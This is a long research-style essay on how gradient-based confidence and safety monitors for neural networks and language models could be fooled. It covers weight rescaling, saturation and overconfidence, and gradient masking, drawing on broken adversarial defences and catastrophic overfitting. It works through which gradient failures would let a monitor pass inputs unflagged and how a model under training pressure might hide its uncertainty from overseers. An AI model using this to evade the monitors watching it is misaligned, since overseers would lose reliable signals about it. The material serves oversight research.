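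Research on flatness ran into the same difficulty. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) corrects for rescaling whole layers by multiplying the measure by the squared size of the weights. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that measures corrected in this way can still change under other rescalings, such as rescaling each neuron separately. The two-ReLU network is an example of this.

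Language models allow these changes too. Many use SwiGLU layers, which spread their input over many channels with one set of weights (the up-projection) and combine the channels with another (the down-projection). *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying a channel's up-projection weights by any nonzero number and dividing its down-projection weights by the same number preserves the layer's output exactly. This scales the gradients of the two sets of weights in opposite directions. Each channel can have its own factor, so the change can affect inputs differently depending on which channels they rely on.

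Engineers already make changes like this for reasons unrelated to monitoring. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a paper on storing a model's weights at lower precision, describes how to fold a normalisation layer's gain (a factor learned for each channel) into the weights that follow it. This changes the gradients for those weights without changing the function the model computes. A monitor set up before this step could give different scores afterwards, even though nobody trained the model against it.

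### Why equivalent networks get different scores

The squared gradient norm is sensitive to rescaling because of the isotropy assumption, that every weight is equally uncertain. In the two-weight network, the gradient is (1, 3). If both weights have a variance of 1, the estimated variance of the output is 1² × 1 + 3² × 1 = 10. Rebalancing divides the first weight by 1.73 and multiplies the second by 1.73, so carrying over the original uncertainty would give them variances of 1/3 and 3. The gradient is now (1.73, 1.73), and the estimate is still 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 3 = 10. The score falls to 6 only if the monitor still uses a variance of 1 for both weights.

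This is a known problem in Bayesian methods for neural networks, which describe uncertainty as a probability distribution over weights. In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) note that common approximations give different probability densities to sets of weights that compute the same function. The estimated uncertainty therefore depends on which of these sets the optimiser reached. In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) trace a closely related problem to the rule for measuring distances between weights. Researchers usually leave this rule unstated and treat it as the same in every coordinate system. The inconsistency disappears if they state the rule and convert it along with the weights. The paper covers changes of coordinates and leaves rescaling within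 one set of coordinates to later work, but the arithmetic in the two-weight example follows the same pattern.

The score does measure roughly how far one small training step would move the output. This can differ between networks that compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that rescaling a ReLU network affects gradient descent even though it doesn't change the function. For a small training step that pushes the output up, the output rises by roughly the step size times the squared gradient norm. With a step size of 0.001, that is 0.010 for the unbalanced pair of weights and 0.006 for the balanced pair. The score fails only as a measure of what the model doesn't know, which is what a user of the monitor wants to find out.

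Correcting for scale does not seem to make the scores of real models comparable either. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on their score from three language models and tested it on a fourth, with and without dividing the score by the squared size of all the model's weights. With the correction, the average AUROC went from 0.48 to 0.46 on TruthfulQA and from 0.44 to 0.46 on TriviaQA, so it stayed below chance on both. When its only input is one score, this type of classifier can only rank answers by that score or in the reverse order, so the fourth model's own scale could not have affected these results. Differences in scale among the other three models could have, because they influence which order the classifier learns. The correction seems to have reversed the order in two of the eight tests, raising the AUROC from 0.45 to 0.55 in one and lowering it from 0.53 to 0.47 in the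 other.

Input gradients are safer in that rescaling the weights can't alter them unless it also changes the network's function. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, their outputs change at the same rate as the input changes, so their input gradients are identical. Input gradients still depend on how the developer represents the input. Dinh and colleagues point out that preprocessing can greatly alter their relative sizes. Expressing pixel brightness from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 255 makes the input gradient 255 times as large. With the representation fixed, training can alter the input gradients only by changing the function. But the changed function may still give the same answers on every input that anyone checks and differ only between those inputs, where its slope can be misleading.

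### Raising confidence until the gradient vanishes

A network can also shrink its gradients by becoming more confident. Suppose a two-class classifier computes a single logit, z = w × x, and turns it into a probability p with the two-class softmax. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the gradient of p with respect to w is p(1 − p) × x. For a given x, this gradient approaches zero as p approaches 1.

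With x = 1, raising w from 1 to 5 raises the logit from 1 to 5 and the probability from 0.731 to 0.993. The squared gradient falls about 870-fold, from 0.039 to 0.000044. The input is the same, and the classifier has not learned anything about it. Researchers call this saturation, which means the output is so close to its limit that changes in the weights hardly affect it.

In a deeper network, the reduction depends on the layer. If training multiplies only the last layer's weights by 5, that layer's squared gradient falls by the same factor of about 870. A change in an earlier layer now affects the logit five times as much, which multiplies its squared gradient by 25, so the net reduction there is about 35-fold. This is still much larger than the reduction from 10 to 6 that rescaling achieved.

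Overconfidence also affects GradNorm. With two classes, V rises from 0.92 to 1.97 in this example, so the score roughly doubles if the features stay the same size. Overconfidence makes an input look safer on both monitors, whereas moving scale between layers raises one of these scores only because of the layer it is computed from.

Saturation can also change how the monitor ranks inputs by uncertainty. At w = 1, an input of x = 0.5 has a probability of 0.62 and a squared gradient of 0.014, compared with 0.039 for x = 1, so the monitor rates x = 0.5 as less uncertain. At w = 5, the order reverses because the squared gradient for x = 0.5 is 0.0012, about 28 times that for x = 1. A new threshold would not restore the earlier order.

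Unlike rescaling, this change alters the outputs, so a calibration check can reveal the problem. If the classifier is right on 73 out of 100 such inputs, its original confidence of 0.731 was well calibrated, and its new confidence of 0.993 is far too high. The change also raises the average task loss on these inputs from 0.58 to 1.36, so training on that loss discourages it, but only where the training data include the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier already fits every training example, higher confidence lowers the task loss. On unlabelled inputs, the task loss has no effect.

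Saturation can help when nobody is training against the score. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that it dampens the parts of the gradient that would expose errors in the isotropy assumption. In their two-class tests, the score ranked inputs almost exactly as a more elaborate estimate did, with rank correlations of 0.98 or higher.

### Monitors that compare directions

Grad Detect and GradSafe use cosine similarity, which ignores a gradient's length. Kamat and colleagues chose it because gradient length varies with text length and other incidental details. Cosine similarity also protects Grad Detect from the rescaling of whole weight matrices, because multiplying a matrix's gradient by 5 or dividing it by 870 doesn't change its cosine similarity to any reference gradient.

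Rescaling can change the score when it changes different parts of the gradient by different amounts. Grad Detect uses the down-projection weights, which can be rescaled channel by channel in a SwiGLU layer. Suppose there are only two channels. The reference gradient for correct answers is (1, 0), the reference for incorrect answers is (0, 1), and a new question has the gradient (1, 1). Its similarity to each reference is 0.71. If rescaling multiplies the first channel's gradient by 3 and the second's by 1/3, the gradient becomes (3, 0.33). The similarity to correct answers rises to 0.99 and the similarity to incorrect answers falls to 0.11, although the model's output has not changed.

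Recomputing the references would not help in this case, because they still point in the same two directions. Retraining the classifier that interprets the similarities would help, because the change applies to every question and keeps the questions in the same order. With thousands of channels and references that mix them, the order may change, so retraining would be less certain to work.

EPGS depends on both the gradient's length and its direction, so shrinking the gradient lowers the score even if the direction is as unstable as before. EPGS uses the gradient of the loss on the model's own answer, and in the saturation example this gradient shrinks about 40-fold.

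### From a possible solution to one that training finds

These examples prove that misleading weights exist, and there are probably far more of them than exact rescaling allows. Roy and colleagues also study weights that give the same outputs only on a chosen set of inputs, which is a much looser requirement than matching on every input. A model with a billion weights that must keep 10,000 probabilities fixed still has at least 999,990,000 independent directions in which its weights can move without changing those probabilities, at least for very small steps. The score can generally change along many of those directions. But an optimiser follows the slope of whatever developers tell it to minimise, rather than searching through all the possible weights.

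The ordinary task loss neither pushes a model towards equivalent, rescaled weights that give a misleading score nor keeps it away from them. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient of a loss has no component along any smooth change of the weights that leaves the loss the same. In a small attention model (attention is the part of a language model that relates words to each other), the measured component was zero to within rounding error, compared with 35% when random numbers replaced the gradient.

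In the two-weight network, making the weights more equal lowers the score without changing the output. The task loss is flat in that direction, so if training differentiates through a penalty on the score, a penalty of any strength will start moving the weights that way. A weaker penalty only moves them more slowly.

Pressure that comes only through the reward does not directly push the model to change its score while keeping its outputs the same. A basic version of such training adds up the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities, giving more weight to better-rewarded answers. These probabilities depend only on the model's outputs, so their gradients have no component along directions in parameter space that leave the outputs unchanged. The model could still drift in those directions without the reward steering it, because training takes steps of finite size and many optimisers rescale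 each entry of the gradient separately.

Random variation in training can also lower the score. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) analyses a loss that stays the same when one weight is multiplied by a number and another is divided by it. Gradient descent on the full data preserves the difference between the squares of the two weights, but stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few random examples at each step, gradually makes the squares equal. In the two-weight network, this would lower the score from 10 to 6 without a monitor. A falling score is therefore weak evidence that a model is responding to a monitor. If a network is already balanced, this form of rescaling would do little to lower its score further.

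An unused feature may not stay unused, because the task loss changes each outgoing weight in proportion to the feature's value times the gap between the predicted probability and the correct label. If the correct class in the three-class example is the one with probability 0.40, the gradient for its new weight is 12 × (0.40 − 1) = −7.2, so training would quickly start to use the feature. Over many inputs, these gradients cancel out if the classifier's probabilities match how often each class is correct whenever the feature is active. A feature that marks an input as ambiguous but carries no information about the answer could therefore remain unused.

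Training for a high GradNorm score also doesn't specifically favor selective hiding. Enlarging any feature by 1 raises the score by V/3, which is 1.13 for the familiar photograph but only 0.17 for the one the classifier is unsure about, so the incentive is strongest on inputs where the classifier is already confident. Concentrating the pressure on unsure inputs would require a different objective, such as a penalty that applies only below a threshold. Even then, the penalty would act only on training inputs, so hiding uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs would require the learned change to carry over to them.

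## What did the broken adversarial defences show about misleading gradients?

Small worked examples prove that a network's gradients can mislead, but not how often this happens in practice. The best evidence on that comes from research on adversarial examples. For several years, researchers published defences that appeared to stop attacks. Others found that many of them left the network about as easy to fool as before and only spoiled the gradients that the attacks used.

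### Why attackers need gradients

In an adversarial example, the change that makes the network err is usually too small for a person to notice. A common limit for images is a change of at most 0.031 to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, and the attacker must decide whether to raise or lower each one.

A single backward pass computes the input gradient, which shows the direction to move each of the image's 3,072 values to raise the loss. Suppose every entry of the gradient has a size of 0.01. Moving each value by 0.031 in its indicated direction raises the loss by about 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031 = 0.95. Moving the values just as far in random directions typically changes the loss by only about 0.02, because the effects mostly cancel out. Strong attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient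 after each one and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range.

An attack that follows a useless gradient does little better than one that makes random changes. So when an attack fails, the classifier may be robust, or its gradients may be useless.

### From gradient masking to obfuscated gradients

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" and showed that an attacker can use a substitute network to find the directions that masking hides. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records the labels it returns and trains the substitute to reproduce them. Adversarial examples built with the substitute's gradients often fool the target too.

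Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data. When those examples changed each input value by 0.15 and the attacker could change it by 0.4, attacks that used the target's own gradients succeeded 43% of the time, while attacks that used a substitute network succeeded 71% of the time. An attacker with full access to the target should do at least as well as one with only a substitute, so the target's own gradients must have been misleading. When the training examples changed each value by 0.3, attacks that used the target's gradients succeeded 30% of the time and those that used a substitute 10%. The larger changes in training seem to have made the network harder to fool.

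Papernot and colleagues also tested defensive distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another network's probabilities while dividing the logits by a temperature, then removes the temperature. This makes the logits larger than in training, so the outputs saturate. A temperature of 5 has the same effect as raising the two-class toy classifier's weight from 1 to 5. Attacks using the distilled network's own gradients failed, but attacks through a substitute succeeded at every temperature. They suggested that the first attacks probably failed because distillation shrinks the gradients near the training examples. A squared-norm monitor would probably have rated such a network as confident near those examples.

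In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The designers of all nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but offered no mathematical proof of it. Seven relied on misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the other partly.

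The other two defences used adversarial training. A network trained on adversarial examples from PGD kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each value by up to 0.031, while an undefended network falls to 0%. A variant trained on attacks that needed less computation kept only 15%, with changes limited to half that size.

### Three kinds of bad gradient and the ways around them

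**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step has no useful derivative or the calculation is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative there is zero. The designers wanted the network to respond less linearly to its input, and the shattering was a side effect. They reported 50% accuracy under attack, or 80% when combined with adversarial training.

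Athalye and colleagues got around this with a substitute gradient. They ran the real network forwards, but on the backward pass they replaced the step causing the problem with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Suppose a defence rounds a value to the nearest 0.1 and the loss is four times the rounded value. The exact derivative is zero almost everywhere. Ignoring the rounding gives a derivative of 4, which correctly predicts that raising the value from 0.5 to 0.7 will raise the loss by 0.8.

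Against this attack, thermometer encoding alone gave 0% accuracy. Adding adversarial training raised this to 30%, which was still lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and was not robust to a stronger one. Training against a poor measure of robustness had therefore produced a less robust network than training against a good measure.

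**Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random neurons in each layer on every run, so a gradient from one run applies to a version of the network that may never recur. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradients from ten runs at every step, which works because the gradient of an average output is the average of the gradients. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had dismissed an attack on the full range of resizing and padding patterns as "computationally impossible". Averaging over the patterns reduced accuracy from the 32.8% they had reported to 0%.

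**Vanishing and exploding gradients** occur when a calculation has many sequential steps, because the backward pass multiplies their rates of change together. A hundred rates of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred rates of 1.1 to about 14,000. Defense-GAN has this problem. It uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image of a handwritten digit. For each input image, it searches for the numbers whose generated image is the closest match, and the classifier receives only that match. The search is a long series of gradient steps, and differentiating through all of them gives an unusable gradient.

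A change of variables avoids the search. The attacker adjusts the short list of numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image that the generator can produce, and a perfect search would return it unchanged. The backward pass then goes through the generator only once. This always produced an adversarial example, with about 1.5 times the distortion needed to fool an undefended classifier. But the real search is imperfect, and it changed these images enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then used a substitute gradient and succeeded 45% of the time, so Defense-GAN counts as only partly broken.

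### A score that gradient descent could not lower

One of the seven, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), is closer to a confidence monitor than the others because it produces a score. It compares an image's activations with those of its nearest neighbours in a batch of normal images. Adversarial images tended to score higher, so LID's designers trained a detector on the scores, although they did not propose the detector as a defence. They tested it with an attack whose objective included a penalty for high scores, and the attack never succeeded.

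Athalye and colleagues traced this failure to the gradient, which reflects only the current nearest neighbours, even though these change as the image changes. They then ignored the detector and built images that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

The result is a reason for caution when training on a penalty's gradient fails to fool a monitor, since the penalty may just be hard to optimise. It also shows that high confidence alone can satisfy a score that nobody was targeting. However, the attackers changed the images and left the network fixed, whereas training against a monitor changes the network.

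Detectors and defences continued to fail in this way. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that researchers evaded ten earlier detection methods, and that others later broke all thirteen defences they examined from 2018 to 2020. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues overcame twelve recent defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), most of which had near-perfect results in their original tests. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that teams of AI agents broke 37% of real-world defences against adversarial examples. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, found no single procedure for detecting masking across deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

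### What bad gradients would do to each monitor

How an obstruction affects a monitor depends first on where the obstruction is. A backward pass starts at the loss and reaches all the weights before it reaches the input. Five of the seven defences transform the image before it enters the classifier, which can block the input gradient but not the gradient for any weight. Thermometer encoding would therefore not obstruct a monitor that uses parameter gradients. An obstruction inside the network would block those gradients, but only for the layers before it.

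Even an obstruction that affects every input can change the monitor's ranking. Suppose the later layers contribute 4 to the squared gradient norm of a familiar input and 3 to that of an unfamiliar one, while the earlier layers contribute 1 and 6. The totals are 5 and 9, so the monitor correctly ranks the unfamiliar input as more uncertain. If a rounding step blocks gradients from reaching the earlier layers, the totals become 4 and 3, and the familiar input looks more uncertain. This blockage would not affect GradNorm, because it uses only the last layer's gradients.

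The table shows what would happen if the gradients that a monitor uses went wrong.

| Failure | Squared gradient norm | GradNorm | EPGS | GradSafe and Grad Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient vanishes | Looks confident | Raises the alarm | Looks confident | No change until the gradient is exactly zero, then undefined |
| Gradient explodes | Raises the alarm | Looks confident | Raises the alarm | No change until the numbers overflow |
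| Gradient is random | Raises the alarm on average | Can look confident | Raises the alarm | Similarities move towards zero |

A shattered gradient that is zero has the same effect as one that has vanished. Numerical instability can also produce NaN ("not a number"), and software treats any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN as false. A rule that flags scores above a threshold, as a squared-norm monitor would, therefore lets the input through, while a rule that accepts only scores above a threshold, as GradNorm's can, flags it.

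A model under pressure from GradNorm would gain nothing from vanishing gradients, since they raise the alarm.

Grünefeld and colleagues average the gradients over an answer's tokens before taking the squared norm, so the score for a long answer can be zero even when no single token's gradient is. If two tokens have gradients of (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each has a squared norm of 9, but their average is zero. A zero score is correct for the average probability, since any small change to the weights raises one token's probability as much as it lowers the other's, but it hides how sensitive each token's probability is.

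Cosine similarity doesn't depend on a gradient's length unless the gradient is zero, when the formula gives 0/0. Software often adds a very small number to the denominator, which makes the result 0. GradSafe flags prompts whose gradients are similar to those of unsafe prompts, so a zero would let the prompt through. Grad Detect's classifier would receive a pattern unlike its training examples and could predict either outcome. A zero gradient would be hard to produce by saturation, because Kamat and colleagues use the loss on a fixed reply such as "Sure". The gradient of that loss vanishes at the output only if the model is almost certain to begin its answer with "Sure", which users would see.

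Randomness biases the scores as well as blurring them. Suppose the true gradient has a squared norm of 1, and independent noise with a mean of zero adds 10. The score then averages 11, so the input looks more uncertain than it is. Averaging the gradients from ten runs before squaring reduces the noise term to 1 and the score to 2. Averaging ten scores would leave the result at 11, because squared noise is always positive and so doesn't cancel out. The noise would also lower the similarity to a perfectly aligned reference from 1 to about 0.3, and averaging ten gradients would raise it to about 0.7. Grad Detect's references are already averages, but each new question supplies only one gradient.

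EPGS would register the noise as instability, since it detects gradients that change direction. The effect on GradNorm depends on the type of noise. Adding random amounts to the features makes their absolute values larger on average, so the input looks more familiar. Randomly switching features off and scaling up the rest to compensate leaves the features' average total size unchanged.

### Where the comparison breaks down

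Designers deliberately built in most of these obstructions, which hid a weakness from an attacker. With a monitor, the concern is that training would produce an obstruction that hides uncertainty from an overseer. Training can't add a rounding step or a source of randomness that the network's architecture lacks, but it can make units saturate, so vanishing gradients are probably the easiest of these failures for a network to learn. Distillation and adversarial training with small changes are early evidence that masking can arise in training.

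The designers also selected among their ideas by testing them with attacks that follow gradients. An idea that broke the gradients would have passed these tests as easily as one that made the network robust. Thermometer encoding shows that this could happen without anyone intending it. A developer who keeps whichever model satisfies a gradient-based monitor could similarly select one with misleading gradients by accident. But the figure of seven out of nine doesn't estimate how often models would hide their uncertainty. The sample is small, it includes only defences that looked successful enough to publish, and each design came from a person with a theory about robustness.

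The workarounds for bad gradients may also be less useful to an overseer than they were to attackers. An attacker can often use just the sign of each gradient entry and correct small errors over many steps, but a monitor computes a score once and compares it with the scores of other inputs. If a smooth replacement is ten times too steep, the signs are still right and the attack still works, but the squared norm of any gradient that passes through it is 100 times too large.

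Substitute gradients can also recover only information that the network's function still contains. When a classifier has become overconfident, its output is saturated and its tiny gradient is accurate. An overseer could remove the shrinkage by taking the gradient of the logit instead of the probability, which works much like a change of variables. But in the one-weight classifier, where the logit is w × x, the logit's gradient with respect to w is always x. It would be the same before and after the classifier became overconfident, so it would not show whether the classifier's confidence was justified.

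Parameter gradients are also harder to check than input gradients. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares tests of adversarial examples with tests of models meant to resist harmful retraining. For adversarial examples, the evaluator has to make sure that the input gradient is smooth and leads to adversarial examples. For retraining, the evaluator has to check parameter gradients, which often have 1,000 times as many entries, and there are more settings to get wrong.

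The biggest difference is that an adversarial image proves the classifier can be fooled, since anyone can run it and see the mistake, while no single input can prove in the same way that a model is unsure and hiding it. An overseer would have to search for signs of hidden uncertainty, and a search that finds nothing may have missed something. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) gives an example from research on attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. Earlier researchers had tested one defence against changes to the attack's loss function, learning rate and starting point, but they missed a weakness because they had not combined a higher learning rate with one particular loss.

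## Does training on a gradient signal teach a network to spoil the signal?

The designers of the broken defences built in most of the obstructions, but training can also make a network's gradients misleading without anyone intending it. The best-studied case is single-step adversarial training, which uses the network's own gradient to help choose its training examples. In many experiments the gradient became useless for choosing them, sometimes within about 100 batches of data. Training with a penalty on the gradient has often had the opposite effect.

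### Two solutions to one training problem

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because PGD computes a new gradient at each of its many steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step instead. It computes the input gradient once and moves every colour value by the full permitted amount in the direction that should raise the loss:

attacked image = image + ε × sign(input gradient),

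where ε is the largest permitted change. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image.

The weights affect this loss by determining both how well the network classifies the attacked image and which attacked image it receives. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) argued that a flexible enough network can therefore minimise the loss in two ways. It can classify every image within the permitted range correctly, or it can have a gradient that leads the attack to an easy image while much harder images remain within range. They call the second solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking.

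Suppose the input is a single number that the attacker may raise by up to 1. In a robust network, the loss rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.12 as the input increases by 1. In a degenerate network, the loss rises to 5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0.12. FGSM uses only the direction of the slope at the start, which is upward in both networks, so it takes the full step in both, and training records a loss of 0.12 for each. An attack with smaller steps would find the degenerate network's peak.

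### A large gradient that points the wrong way

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate solution in a version of Inception v3, an image classifier, that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with a single-step attack. They first compared this attack with a multi-step one on 1,000 images. Against an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack reached on average 19% of the multi-step attack's loss. Against the adversarially trained version, it reached only 7%. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes to an image fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

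They then tried the attacked images on other classifiers. In Inception v4, an undefended classifier, images made with the ordinary Inception v3 caused errors 39.2% of the time, compared with only 31.1% for images made with the adversarially trained version. So training had made the attacks weaker in general, as well as making the network better at resisting them.

An attack that moves the image in a random direction before computing the gradient raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image gave a worse first step than a random direction did. For the ordinary network, two gradient steps worked better than a random step followed by one gradient step.

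The network had still gained some real robustness, since the two-step attack fooled the ordinary version 86.3% of the time. Its input gradient was also larger, with an average size of 0.17 compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network. A monitor that treated large input gradients as a sign of uncertainty would therefore have rated the network as less confident after this training. The training had damaged the gradient's direction, which matters to FGSM because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

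### Collapse within a single epoch

For several years, FGSM training had a reputation for failing against stronger attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it could work if each attack started from a random point within the permitted range. They allowed changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, or 0.031, the limit in many CIFAR-10 tests. The classifier's accuracy under PGD was 0.00% without the random start and 44.01% with it, but accuracy fell to 0.00% when they lengthened the step to 16 levels. They named the failure catastrophic overfitting because robustness disappeared suddenly during training.

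Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at an image and at a random point nearby, dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

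Until then the single-step attack had worked almost as well as PGD, and the average losses under the two attacks had never differed by more than 5%. So gradients that had been accurate for more than 20 epochs could still become inaccurate in the next one. A developer who validates a monitor early in training could be misled in the same way.

Even a small network can fail this way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which are small pattern detectors that the layer slides across an image. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified tiny amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

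The failure doesn't require a differentiated penalty either. In Wong and colleagues' procedure, the weight update treats the attacked image as fixed, so the optimiser never calculates how changing a weight would weaken the attack, yet the gradients still became misleading. Reward-only training also passes no derivative through the monitor, so it may carry the same risk. However, the network's outputs changed too in their experiments, so the result does not show that reward-only training would find weights that alter parameter gradients while leaving every output unchanged.

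### Why the collapse happens

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing the randomness and shortening the step from 8 levels to 7, the average length that random starts produce. They stopped both runs before any collapse, and accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts. They concluded that random starts help mainly by making the changes to the input smaller. FGSM treats the loss as a straight line, which is a better approximation over short distances.

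Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found that a collapsed network has overfitted to the step length. One network trained on steps of 8 levels was accurate against FGSM steps of 6 levels but much less accurate against steps of 2, which should be easier to resist. The similarity between the gradients at the start and end of each attack began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. As a remedy, they adjust the step length during training as the curvature of the loss surface changes.

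Two other papers look at what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsing network almost completely forgets the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, because the network responds to trigger patterns in the attacks instead of to the image. On either account, the network's function changes substantially, but its gradient reflects only part of the change.

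*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) questions whether the training objective rewards the collapse. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% in either direction and ended no lower than it began, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared.

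If Pan is right, a gradient can become misleading without any reward for it, because nothing in the loss pulls the weights back. But two things suggest that the training objective still plays a part. First, Pan trained with label smoothing, which assigns some of the target probability to wrong classes. This keeps the loss above zero, so a 7.5% change in the loss may be a larger share of the part that training could still remove. Second, resetting the weights to their running average failed to rescue plain FGSM training. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift that also shifts the average, so the movement was not purely random.

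Pan found that the images that lost their robustness first were those where the correct class had the smallest lead over the others before the collapse. Their median lead was 1.02 logits, compared with 1.62 for the rest. Images lost their robustness in a similar order in an independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48. The damage therefore began with the inputs on which the classifier was already least sure, which are the most important ones for a confidence monitor to flag.

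Some checks did not detect the collapse. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack was succeeding almost every time. In another run, the ten-step test on validation images and the gradient similarity showed no sign of collapse through the end of the run, but accuracy on test images fell to 25.6% under a 50-step attack. Pan concluded that the network had memorised the validation images.

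### Penalising the signs of masking

If gradient masking leaves a measurable trace, developers can add a penalty for it to the loss. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) tested three such penalties on CIFAR-10. Without a penalty, FGSM training produced a network with 98.54% accuracy under FGSM, higher than its 94.04% on unaltered images, but only 0.01% under PGD.

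| Penalty added to FGSM training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.04% | 0.01% |
| Outputs differ between a single-step and a multi-step attack | 84.68% | 46.81% |
| Outputs differ between FGSM with and without a random first step | 83.51% | 49.07% |
| Loss fails to rise as the attack gets larger | 80.95% | 40.13% |

Training with PGD itself gave 86.30% on unaltered images and 47.92% under PGD, so the first two penalties came close to the slower method.

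The first penalty needed only one multi-step attack in each batch. To check that the penalty was responsible, Vivek and Babu trained a classifier of handwritten digits with the same extra attack but no penalty. Its accuracy under PGD was 0.97%, compared with 88.76% with the penalty. Without the penalty, multi-step attacks had to make up at least 40% of the batch before robustness improved much. A few slow measurements can therefore keep many fast ones accurate, if training penalises disagreement between them. To do the same for a confidence monitor, a developer would need a second measure of uncertainty that is harder to distort.

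Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own penalty, GradAlign, acts directly on gradients. It adds

1 − cosine similarity of g and g′

to the loss, where g is the input gradient at an image and g′ is the input gradient at a random point nearby. The optimiser differentiates through both gradients, which makes training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone. GradAlign prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even with changes of 32 levels, and in a separate test with 200 epochs of training.

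GradAlign's formula has the same form as one of the two factors in EPGS, which also measures whether a gradient changes direction when noise is added to the input. GradAlign is therefore evidence that a network trained by backpropagating through a penalty on unstable gradients can become smoother around its training images. It does not show that the network would become more accurate. EPGS also uses parameter gradients, and saturation would still lower its score.

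Penalties of this kind don't always transfer to new settings. Pan compares published methods by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. NuAT, which penalises certain differences between the outputs for original and attacked images, reached 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes. Pan attributes the drop to a penalty that is too strong for harder datasets. ELLE, which penalises the loss for departing from a straight line, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of about 25 points between runs. GradAlign averaged 47.99% and varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.62 points.

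### Penalising the size of the input gradient

A more direct approach adds the squared size of the input gradient to the loss. This looks like an invitation to mask, since the network could satisfy the penalty by flattening the loss only at the training images. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledge that several defences based on small gradients had failed for such reasons. They derived a condition that separates real robustness from a gradient that is merely small. No change of size ε can fool the classifier if

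(m − ω) / G ≥ ε,

where m is the correct class's lead over the next best class, G is the size of the gradient of that lead, and ω is the largest error from treating the loss as a straight line within the permitted range.

For example, suppose the lead is 0.6, the gradient size is 10 and ε is 0.031. If the straight-line error is at most 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.05, which is above ε, so the classifier is safe. If the error could be 0.5, the left-hand side falls to 0.01 and the guarantee no longer holds, although the gradient is the same size. Shrinking the gradient also doesn't help if the lead shrinks with it.

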